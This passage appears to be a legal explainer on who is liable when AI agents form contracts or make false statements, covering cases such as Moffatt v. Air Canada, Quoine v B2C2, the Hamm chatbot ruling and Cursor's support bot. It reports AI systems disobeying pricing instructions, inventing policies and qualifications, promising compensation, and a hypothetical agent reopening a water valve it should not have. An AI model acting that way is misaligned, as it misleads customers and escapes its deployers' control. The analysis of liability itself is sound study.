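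In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which the law firm Proskauer says is in force in every state except New York. Section 14 covers electronic agents, a category that the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets as broad enough to include AI agents. Under Maine's version, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract, for instance when the person freely takes a step that they have reason to know will make the software complete the deal.

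The café owner did that by accepting the quote. Section 14 stops the wholesaler from arguing that there is no contract because no employee read the order. But it leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, including whether the wholesaler is bound by a price it never wanted. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule for interstate commerce, which applies if the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound.

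UETA's drafters, who finished in 1999, assumed that software could act only within its programming. But they foresaw programs that learn and write their own instructions, and left the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

English judges reached a similar result without a statute. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. In 2007 the High Court applied the same idea to software that priced insurance and issued policies without consulting the insurers. The insurers had set the criteria in advance, and the policies bound them even if they didn't yet know the policies existed.

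UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 5 protects contracts against the objection that no human reviewed them, much as UETA does. Unless the parties have agreed on their own procedure, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected.

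The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the Model Law describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. To identify the user, it suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. All three answers indicate that the user is the wholesaler, not the vendor that hosts the agent. The Model Law doesn't affect the wholesaler's claims against that vendor. It also doesn't displace agency law, since a person may use a system on somebody else's behalf.

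### The insurer that blamed its computer

Companies were blaming computers for their contracts long before language models existed. *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst*, a 1972 decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, concerned a Kansas driver whose car insurance had lapsed in August 1969 because he hadn't paid. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium, then went to State Farm's local agent and told him about the accident.

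The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. By Monday the area's claims adjuster and a claims superintendent knew the facts and doubted that the driver had cover. Meanwhile another department entered the cheque into the computer, which reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm sent notice of the reinstatement on 10 October. It took the company more than a month to tell the driver that his cover had started only at about 1 p.m. on 4 October.

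State Farm argued that it had not knowingly given up its right to refuse cover, because the reinstatement came from the "unyielding and unimaginative processes of a computer". The court held it to the policy, writing that "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The company was responsible for what all its departments knew between them, and its staff could have prevented the reinstatement by entering the missing facts.

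The case helps the café owner, but its facts differ from those of the chair deal. State Farm's computer followed its programming, using the information it had, and the court traced the error to employees. The wholesaler would complain that its agent disobeyed an instruction. That makes it easier to call the price a mistake, but no easier to blame the mistake on someone else. The driver had also told State Farm the truth from the start, and the company had weeks to correct the notice. A wholesaler whose staff saw the 40% quote on a dashboard and did nothing would be in much the same position as State Farm.

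### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

A Chinese ruling seems to point the other way. In June 2025 a man used a general-purpose AI app to look up a university. The app gave him false information about a campus and did not correct it when he objected. According to City News Service, it wrote, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,000), and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the app's developer there for 9,999 yuan.

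The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news outlet, reports two reasons why the promise didn't bind the company. AI has no legal status, so it can't make a binding declaration of intent, and the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on the company's behalf. The court separately considered whether the developer was at fault for the false campus information.

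The AI agent's lack of legal status can't settle the wholesaler's case. A ticket machine has no legal status either, but the car park still has a contract with the driver. If software is a tool, it doesn't need an intention of its own, because the company expresses its intention by using it.

The two cases differ on authorisation. The Hangzhou developer ran an app that answers questions on any subject, and nothing about the service suggested that the company would pay for wrong answers. The app was not selling the man anything when it made the promise, and he gave nothing in return, which alone would usually defeat his claim in English or American law. The wholesaler gave its agent the price list and the job of quoting from it, connected it to the order system and stood to receive $6,000. A court could accept all of the Hangzhou reasoning about authorisation and still hold the wholesaler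 to its agent's offer.

Companies whose agents only handle support fall somewhere in between. If such an agent offers an unhappy customer a $500 credit, a court applying apparent authority would ask whether customers could reasonably think that support staff give credits that large. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian chatbot decision that lawyers cite most often in this area, doesn't settle the question because it concerned a false statement about fares.

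### Forty per cent off

The café owner has a good claim. The agent named the goods, quantity and price and confirmed the order, so there was an offer and an acceptance. The message came from the wholesaler's system, and the wholesaler had given buyers good reason to think that its agent could quote prices. If similar chairs cost $9,000 elsewhere, the owner can buy those and claim the extra $3,000.

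The wholesaler could have best protected itself with a clause in its terms of sale saying that no order binds it until a member of staff confirms. The agent's quote would then have been only an invitation to negotiate, provided that the buyer had notice of the clause and the agent's confirmation did not contradict it. The European Law Institute, a body of academics and practitioners, is writing standard clauses for this kind of trade. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains a working draft that the Institute has not yet approved.

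Without such a clause, the wholesaler has to plead mistake. Under English law this fails if the buyer neither knew nor had reason to know of the error, and a 40% discount may not give the buyer reason to know, because furniture sellers do clear old stock at 40% off. American law is a little more generous to the seller. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a car dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995, about 32% too low. The Supreme Court of California let the dealer out of the contract even though the buyer had no reason to suspect the error, because the dealer had acted in good faith and enforcing the price would have been unconscionable.

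A Californian wholesaler would cite that case, and might win if the order would cause it a serious loss. But the dealer's mistake came from a newspaper's typesetting, whereas the wholesaler chose to let a language model quote prices without a check. American courts can refuse relief to a party that knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway. A buyer could argue that anyone who uses such an agent to sell, knowing that it sometimes fails to follow instructions, has accepted that risk.

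The café owner's claim would be much weaker, and might fail, if the agent had said earlier in the chat that 10% was its maximum, or if the owner had got the discount by inventing a promise from the manager.

### Ninety-nine per cent off

Now suppose the agent offers the same chairs at 99% off, or $2 each, and the owner orders all 50 for $100. The message still comes from the wholesaler's system, and quoting prices is still the agent's job, but the owner now knows the price is a mistake. The law does not let a buyer snap up an offer that he knows the seller did not mean.

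In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), London merchants offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant per piece. Since about three skins make a pound, that cut the price by roughly two-thirds. The trade always priced skins by the piece, and so had the two sides in their earlier negotiations, so the court found that the buyer must have known of the mistake and ruled against him. In *Digilandmall* (2005), an employee in Singapore accidentally listed a printer worth S$3,854 online for S$66, about 98% off. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, and the seller's system confirmed the orders automatically. Singapore's highest court held the contracts void.

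Neither case sets a percentage discount at which a price becomes an obvious mistake. Courts look at the trade, the quantity ordered, and what the buyer said and did at the time. Details other than the price can also reveal a mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of a purchasing agent that books a hotel in France and leaves a note that the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas.

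How much the other side must have known about a mistake varies by country. In Singapore, a contract is void if the other side actually knew of a mistake about its terms, but judges can infer that knowledge from what a reasonable person would have realised, and deliberately not looking counts as knowing. In the United States, it is normally enough that the buyer had reason to know of the mistake. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) doesn't change this for the wholesaler. Its rule on errors can let individuals undo mistakes they make when dealing with a company's software, but its commentary leaves errors by the software mostly to the law of mistake.

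Under Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, which is optional, the buyer can't rely on the system's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it *and* the buyer knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. At 40% off, the wholesaler fails the second condition. At 99% off it meets the second, but the first is harder to meet, because language models are known to break their instructions now and then, and a buyer could argue that the wholesaler should have expected this. On that reading, the rule protects a company less as its agent's unreliability becomes better known.

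That can't be quite what the drafters wanted. Their guide states that the rule focuses mainly on AI systems with unpredictable outputs. During the drafting, some also supported reading "unexpected" to mean an outcome that would have led the company to refuse the deal or insist on fundamentally different terms. Chairs at $2 fit that description. Article 8 also preserves the ordinary law of mistake, which the wholesaler could fall back on.

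### When nobody on either side reads the price

The café owner who types "yes" to $2 chairs knows the price is a mistake, but if his purchasing software accepts the offer overnight, it is much harder to say who knew. The leading judgment on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform and was also its main market-maker, constantly placing orders so that others had someone to trade with. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders. The program lost its access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin, and within six days hardly any of these orders were left. The platform then classed two customers who had borrowed ether as at risk of being unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

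The best available price came from B2C2, another trading firm, whose software defaulted to 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, and received about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms made filled orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. The judges reasoned that the programmer's knowledge is what counts with such software. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he wrote the program, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to profit from that. Anything he or the person running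 the software learned later also counts, but only up to the time the contract was made.

B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep his software running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He had not foreseen the chain of failures that led to the trades. The majority also doubted that there was a relevant mistake, because both sides' programs had worked as designed and the customers had been wrong about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of the trades.

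This last point might not help a buyer of $2 chairs, because the wholesaler's agent did not work as intended. The test for knowledge would help the café owner if he had told his software to buy suitable chairs under $150. He would not have been thinking about pricing errors, so on the majority's approach the order might well stand. If he had read the offer himself, the order would not stand. A buyer who set up software to hunt for sellers' errors would lose whether or not he read the offer.

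Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have set the trades aside, since nobody had yet relied on them and reversing them was easy. His test gives the sensible answer for the chairs because it treats the buyer the same whether he or his software clicked. The majority objected that traders who choose automated dealing give up a last look at the price, and that courts should not give it back afterwards.

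Most new purchasing agents run on language models and are not deterministic, so there may be no programmer whose state of mind explains a particular purchase. *Quoine* doesn't settle whose knowledge counts in that case, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines that question under Singapore law. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a general rule on state of mind, based on how a system is designed and put into operation, but dropped it and left the matter to judges.

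## When a company pays for false statements by its AI agent

A customer can lose money by relying on an AI agent's wrong answer about, for example, whether a fare is refundable or a spare part fits. Unless the answer became part of a contract, the company has broken no promise, and negligence law seldom covers purely economic loss. The main exception is negligent misrepresentation, which makes people liable for careless statements that others reasonably rely on.

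English law has recognised the exception since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency lost about £17,000 after relying on a bank's reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that someone who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to the person who relies on it. The bank still won, because it had given the reference "without responsibility".

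### What the customer must prove

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out the five elements of negligent misrepresentation in Canadian law, which resemble those in England and most American states.

The company must have owed the customer a duty of care. In Canada and England, a business usually owes one when it answers its own customers' questions, but New York courts require a special relationship that an ordinary buyer and seller rarely have. The statement must also have been untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and the company must have been careless in making it. The customer must have reasonably relied on the statement. That reliance must have caused a loss, so a customer who noticed the error before losing anything has no claim.

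English law is more favourable to a customer who then made a contract with the company. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the company must pay unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it until the contract was made, which is hard to prove when nobody at the company had read the statement.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it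 did not accept such requests after the trip.

An airline employee told Moffatt by phone that the discounted fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for the discount afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket out for C$794.98 and later one back for C$845.38, then applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

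Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

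Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a service provider dealing with a consumer. He found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, since it did not explain why customers should trust its web page more than its chatbot, or why they should check one against the other. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was therefore reasonable. The airline also invoked the terms of its tariff but did not provide a copy.

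Rivers calculated the damages as C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the price of the same flights with C$380 fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. He made two C$10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour, and his method actually gives damages of C$670.88.

The method of calculating damages favoured Moffatt. Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put claimants where they would have been without the false statement, and Moffatt gave evidence that they would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. The award instead gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described, which comes close to enforcing a promise. A stricter court could have asked whether the seats were worth their price that day, and might have awarded nothing if they were.

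*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. The tribunal is an online body that handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and the tribunal's rulings do not bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case from written submissions.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, so it is also unclear what kind of software it was. The conversation was 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been choosing from answers that people had written. Carelessness is easier to identify if an employee typed the sentence about 90 days than if a language model composed it.

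### Whose statement it is

A German case comes closer to today's agents. Aesthetify sells beauty treatments, and its managing directors and public faces are two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 somebody asked the AI chatbot on the company's website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered that they were and offered to arrange an appointment. In reply to two further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Neither doctor had any specialist qualification.

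The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association in May 2026. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that its source material contained no such claim. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool the company used to speak to customers. The court's best evidence that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot was that the company had it reprogrammed after the association complained, adding an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist.

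The court compared the chatbot with a program that assembled contracts from a customer's answers, whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had attributed to the program's operator in 2021. No human decided on each document in that case either, but the company had decided to offer the service. The Hamm court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers that, under English law, a person or company may be liable for AI-generated statements it has "adopted, authorised or held out" as its own, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. An employee who endorses the agent's answer and forwards it to a customer has probably adopted it. A company that gives an agent the job of answering questions about fares will find it hard to deny that it authorised the answers. It can also hold them out as its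 own by putting the agent on its website because, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports, a business may be representing that everything there carries its authority.

Search engines are harder cases, since they mostly pass on what others have written. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, nevertheless held Google directly responsible for its AI search summaries on 28 May. Two related publishing companies had sued. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for one company's name with the German word for "scam", and that search produced a summary that began with "Yes". The summary linked the publishers to subscription traps and to disreputable firms with which they had no connection.

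Google argued that it only displayed other people's information. The court found that the AI had written its own text with its own structure, and that none of the linked pages connected the publishers to those firms. Google could have checked the summary against the pages behind it. The judges also worried that nobody might be liable for the summary if Google was not, because the publishers couldn't sue the pages' authors over claims those authors had never made.

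Four days later LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a different view of the same kind of product. A perfume company objected to summaries that listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court refused an injunction because Google neither steered the content of the summaries nor gave the impression that they were its own commercial communication. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) considers the Berlin view closer to how AI search works, and warns that Munich's could push providers to remove too much.

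The outcomes differ partly because the legal tests differ. The Berlin case was decided mainly under EU trade mark law, which applies only if the defendant uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the summaries in that case repeated comparisons from other websites. A digital employee's statements would probably count as the deployer's own commercial communication even under the Berlin test, because they describe the deployer's goods and prices in order to sell them.

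### Carelessness when nobody wrote the sentence

Even when the statement counts as the company's, a customer suing for negligence must still show a lack of care. But DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) points to signs in *Moffatt* and the Hamm case that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell customers. The firm adds that neither case involved a major incident and that it had found no similar American decision by mid-June.

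That reading goes further than the Hamm and Munich rulings require. Both courts ordered the company to stop, and German law grants such an order without proof of fault. Aesthetify also had to pay the association €260 for its warning letter, and faces fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. No patient received compensation. A patient who had booked a treatment because of the false titles could claim it under the same unfair competition statute, but would have to prove intent or negligence.

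Rivers awarded money in *Moffatt*, but inferred carelessness from little more than the wrong answer and a company that couldn't explain it. Slaughter and May reports that the Taskforce suggests looking for the careless act behind the output, such as a decision about design, testing or deployment. Suppose a hotel chain's agent answers 10,000 questions a week and gets 20 wrong. If each wrong answer proves carelessness, the chain pays 20 times. Under the Taskforce's approach, it pays only for wrong answers that better choices would have prevented, and a guest misled by a rare and unforeseeable error is in the same position as the flooded bookshop.

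The Hamm judges found that even if liability depended on a duty to take precautions, Aesthetify would have breached that duty. Patients choosing a cosmetic doctor obviously ask about qualifications, healthcare demands particular care, and the filter was easy to add, so the company should have tested that question before launch. The same reasoning works for other predictable questions, such as those about refund deadlines at an airline or allergens at a restaurant. It is less help to a customer who asks an unusual question, and the court left open whether a company is liable for mistakes that a user provokes with leading questions.

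California law bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but DLA Piper notes that they may still present evidence about foreseeability.

A company that knows its AI agent is making a false statement may be liable for deceit, the tort of fraudulent misrepresentation. Deceit requires a defendant who knows that a statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. Air Canada's representative told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. If a company acknowledges an error like this but leaves the false answer in place for months, later customers may have a claim for fraud.

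### "This assistant may make mistakes"

Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* advises companies to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI and that its output may be inaccurate. A warning can defeat a claim by showing either that the company never took responsibility for the answer, as with the bank in *Hedley Byrne*, or that the customer was unreasonable to rely on it.

In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned the journalist during the conversation that it could not open the document he was asking about, he knew that it made things up, and he quickly established that the story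 was false.

A shop's customer is in a different position, and the German courts gave little weight to general knowledge about AI. Google's lawyers told the Munich court that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be so. But a publisher does not usually escape liability for a false statement because readers could have discovered the truth, and a newspaper can be liable for a misleading front page regardless of what is in the article inside. The summary made sense on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

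Google replied that "people can dig deeper and verify", as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports. Google plans to appeal, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

The Hamm judges said more bluntly that they knew of no rule of experience that consumers distrust chatbots. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if its customers had been so suspicious of it.

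These rulings leave open whether a clear on-screen warning could protect a company, since the answers in both cases lacked one. The wording would matter. "This assistant may make mistakes" appears with right and wrong answers alike, so Moffatt couldn't have told from it which sentence to check. With "I can't confirm refund rules; please read this page before you book", a customer knows what to check before paying. The drawback for the company is that an agent that gives this warning no longer does part of its job.

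Under English law, a company can rely on a notice that excludes liability for careless statements only if the notice is reasonable or, for consumers, fair. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor's disclaimer failed against the buyer of a modest house, who had paid for the valuation through her mortgage lender and was unlikely to commission another. A customer who can reach a company only through its AI agent could make a similar argument.

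A disclaimer to the customer does little to protect the people an agent makes claims about. Suppose a sales agent emails a prospect that the prospect's current supplier is about to lose its licence. The supplier never saw the disclaimer, which would help the sender only if it stopped readers from believing the claim.

Introducing the agent as a member of staff weakens the warning further. A first name and job title in the signature are strong evidence that the company presented the message as its own. They also undermine the argument that everybody knows AI makes mistakes, because the customer may not know that AI is involved.

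### Sam from support

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI code editor made by the American company Anysphere, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI system named "Sam" replied by email that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. There was no such policy. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where other subscribers said they were cancelling.

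Michael Truell, a co-founder, publicly apologised and blamed an incorrect answer from a "front-line AI support bot". The company refunded the user and began labelling AI replies in its support email. The logouts came from a software fault that appeared on slow connections.

Cursor paid the refund without a court case. Its AI agent had made the false statement in the company's name, but a subscriber who cancelled over it had lost perhaps part of a $20 monthly fee, far less than a lawsuit costs. Cursor probably lost more than any of its customers did. The refund came quickly because the users were programmers who compared their experiences in public, which a shop's customers rarely do.

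Sam also made the opposite mistake to the Air Canada chatbot's by denying customers something they already had. A false refusal doesn't take away their rights. If an agent wrongly tells the buyer of the broken $60 lamp that the return period has ended, the buyer can still demand the refund under the contract, without proving negligence. But if the buyer believes the agent, they will probably throw the lamp away and never learn that they could have had the refund.

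## The company's own duty to choose, limit and supervise its AI agents

The bookshop in the flood example recovered nothing because the property manager had been careful. If the manager had been careless in choosing the agent, deciding what it could control or watching what it did, the bookshop could have sued the manager in negligence for its own fault. The software's legal status would then hardly matter. People who have no contract with the company using the agent usually have no better claim than negligence, and it seldom covers purely economic loss.

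### Careless employers

Under section 7.05 of the Restatement of Agency, employers and other principals can be liable for managing their agents badly. Open Casebook, a free collection of legal teaching materials, summarises the test as negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising the agent. For example, a haulage firm would be liable if it kept on a driver it knew drank at work and he then hit somebody while drunk. Unlike vicarious liability, the claim requires fault by the employer, but it can cover conduct outside the job, such as an assault by an employee whose violent record the employer ignored.

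This is only a model for AI agents, because software does not meet the American Law Institute's definition of an agent. Following it too closely could hurt claimants. In *Schoff v. Combined Insurance* (1999), the Iowa Supreme Court held that an employer is not liable for negligent supervision unless the employee's own conduct was actionable, and courts in some other states agree. Software does not commit torts, so a claimant in Iowa or those states could lose by pleading negligent supervision of an AI agent. A claim for ordinary negligence in using a tool has no such condition, so a shopkeeper who leaves a faulty heater on overnight may be liable for a fire next door.

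### Careless choices about software

English law reaches a similar result through ordinary negligence. Whittaker reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. When an AI system acts autonomously, much depends on its "capabilities and limitations", its level of autonomy and the supervision it received or should have received, according to a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

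The first factor bears mainly on selection. Suppose the property manager had rented an agent sold for answering tenants' emails and connected it to the building's valves. That would be careless if the vendor's documents showed that nobody had tested the agent on such equipment, however well it wrote emails. Whittaker lists comparable failings for professionals such as lawyers and architects, including using an unsuitable model, skipping due diligence and failing to test the output. (A professional can also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.) Contracts can make it harder for a deployer to plead ignorance. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) notes that model developers may seek terms making the deployer responsible for testing, implementation and ongoing oversight.

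Giving an agent too much access is often the easiest failing to prove. The property manager's agent needed to read repair requests and call plumbers, but it may not have needed the power to reopen a closed valve. If it did, the company could have used ordinary program code to block the command until the plumber marked the job as finished. The bookshop would have to show only what permissions the agent had and why a sensible company would have withheld one of them, not why a language model overlooked a note.

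American judges sometimes assess supervision with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm's probability multiplied by its size. If having someone on call to approve every valve reopening costs $2,000 a year and would prevent a 2% yearly chance of a $40,000 flood, the expected loss is $800, so the company can reasonably do without that person.

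Then, in one month, the agent overlooks two plumbers' notes. No damage follows, but both errors are in the log, and a sensible company would now raise its estimate of the yearly chance of a flood to perhaps 10%. The expected loss becomes $4,000, and leaving the agent unchanged is now careless, like keeping on the driver who drinks. The company can't defend itself by saying it didn't read the log, because the test includes what it should have known.

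Courts seldom have such precise figures, and English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula. The formula also assumes that the person on call would notice the error. The next section covers the evidence on whether they would.

### Would the precaution have helped?

The bookshop must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the flood. If the agent turned on the water at 2 a.m., it made no difference that the company skipped its usual 8 a.m. check of the agent's work, but requiring approval before the valve opened would have prevented the flood. When an action is hard to undo, claimants will therefore look for a missing approval or block more than a missing review.

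Sometimes several careless parties contribute to one loss. Shoosmiths reports that the Taskforce's final statement adds a discussion of "material contribution", a principle that courts have used mostly in industrial disease and medical cases. Under this principle, a court can hold a party liable for contributing materially to damage even if no party meets the usual test, that the damage would not have happened without its act. The Taskforce gives the example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other using an AI system, that carelessly release equal amounts of waste into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. The principle might also apply to a deployer with loose settings and a vendor with a defective update, but it is uncertain how far judges will extend it beyond industrial disease and medical cases.

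In fraud cases, a criminal's deliberate act often breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the loss. According to Freshfields, the Taskforce draws a comparison with a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable for a stabbing. The Taskforce makes exceptions for AI that is obviously dangerous and for a company that could and should have prevented the misuse. A deployer that left customer authentication switched off, so that a stranger could get its agent to refund somebody else's order, fits the second exception well.

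The claimant's own carelessness reduces the damages but, as the Taskforce stresses, never removes them entirely. The Taskforce gives the examples of a user who ignores warnings from an AI system and one who fails to step in when errors first appear. These are more likely to apply to a business customer than to a private one, and could also apply to the deployer when it sues its vendor.

### California bars one excuse

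Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The rule applies to model developers, vendors and deployers. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and so covers every digital employee described so far.

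Under the statute, a defendant can still raise "any other affirmative defense", including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". The table shows how the statute applies to the flood, with the bookshop claiming $40,000 in California.

| What the property manager argues | Can it argue this? | Effect if the jury accepts it |
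|---|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to reopen the valve | No | None |
| Two months of tests showed no such error, and nobody in the trade had heard of one | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability | The claim fails |
| The pipe would have burst that night anyway | Yes, as evidence on causation | The claim fails |
| The vendor's faulty update was 30% to blame | Yes, as evidence of another's fault | The bookshop can still collect all $40,000 from the property manager, which can seek $12,000 from the vendor |
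| The bookshop ignored a water alarm and was 25% to blame | Yes, as evidence of another's fault | The bookshop gets $30,000 |

The fourth row depends on a general California rule that makes each party at fault liable for the whole of an economic loss, such as ruined stock, but only for its own share of non-economic harm, such as pain.

The statute therefore changes less than its wording suggests. It creates no duty and does not make anyone liable without fault, so the careful property manager in the original example would still win. The company that ignored two missed notes would probably have lost without the statute. The barred argument would have been most useful in cases between these two, where a somewhat careless company could say that the agent's own decision had broken the chain of causation, as a stranger's decision might. The Taskforce sees little room for this argument in English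 law, partly because treating autonomous acts like human decisions could leave nobody legally responsible.

Californian courts will have to separate two arguments that sound much alike. A defendant may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but may argue that nobody could have predicted what it did. A skilled defence lawyer will try to present the first argument as the second, and a judge may find it hard to stop evidence of the model's unpredictability from supporting both.

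### What British regulators expect

A negligence claim needs a claimant with the right kind of loss and enough money at stake to justify a lawsuit, but a regulator can act without either. A buyer who is denied a $60 refund is unlikely to sue, whereas a regulator can act on behalf of thousands of such buyers, often without proving that the company was careless.

The CMA, Britain's competition and consumer authority, published guidance on AI agents on 9 March 2026. It expects a business to train its agent to respect customers' legal and contractual rights, test it before release and have a person actively check its decisions. The business should tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect what they decide. If it buys the agent, it should check that the supplier has taken the proper steps. When the agent goes wrong, the business should fix its prompts or workflows quickly, especially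 if many customers or vulnerable ones are affected.

One of the CMA's examples is an agent that handles refunds. Somebody with suitable experience should regularly read its exchanges with customers and check that its decisions match the type of refund request, the time limit and the amount due. If the agent keeps overlooking the shop's extended returns policy, the shop should correct it quickly. The shop in the first section, where somebody typed fourteen days instead of thirty, would catch its error this way if the reviewer compared refusals with the published policy. The CMA does not specify how many conversations to read or how often, so each shop must work out a sensible sample for the number of refunds it handles.

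The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court. For a retailer that sells £50 million a year, the maximum is £5 million. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), by the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, reports 20 investigations since the regime began. Between April and mid-October 2026 the CMA imposed fines of more than £11.8 million, which do not go to customers, and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress for them.

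The guidance does not bind a court in a negligence case, but it may be evidence of what a reasonable business does. A deployer that never reviewed its agent's work would have trouble explaining why it ignored such plain advice.

DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which individuals use to shop or manage their own affairs. It does not cover digital employees. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about the firms that bring personal agents to market. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK eight days later, the CMA (2026) said that the same consumer protection rules apply to it as to any other product. The same principle applies to a shop's refund agent, but the practical instructions for the shop are in the March guidance.

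### Banks and other financial firms

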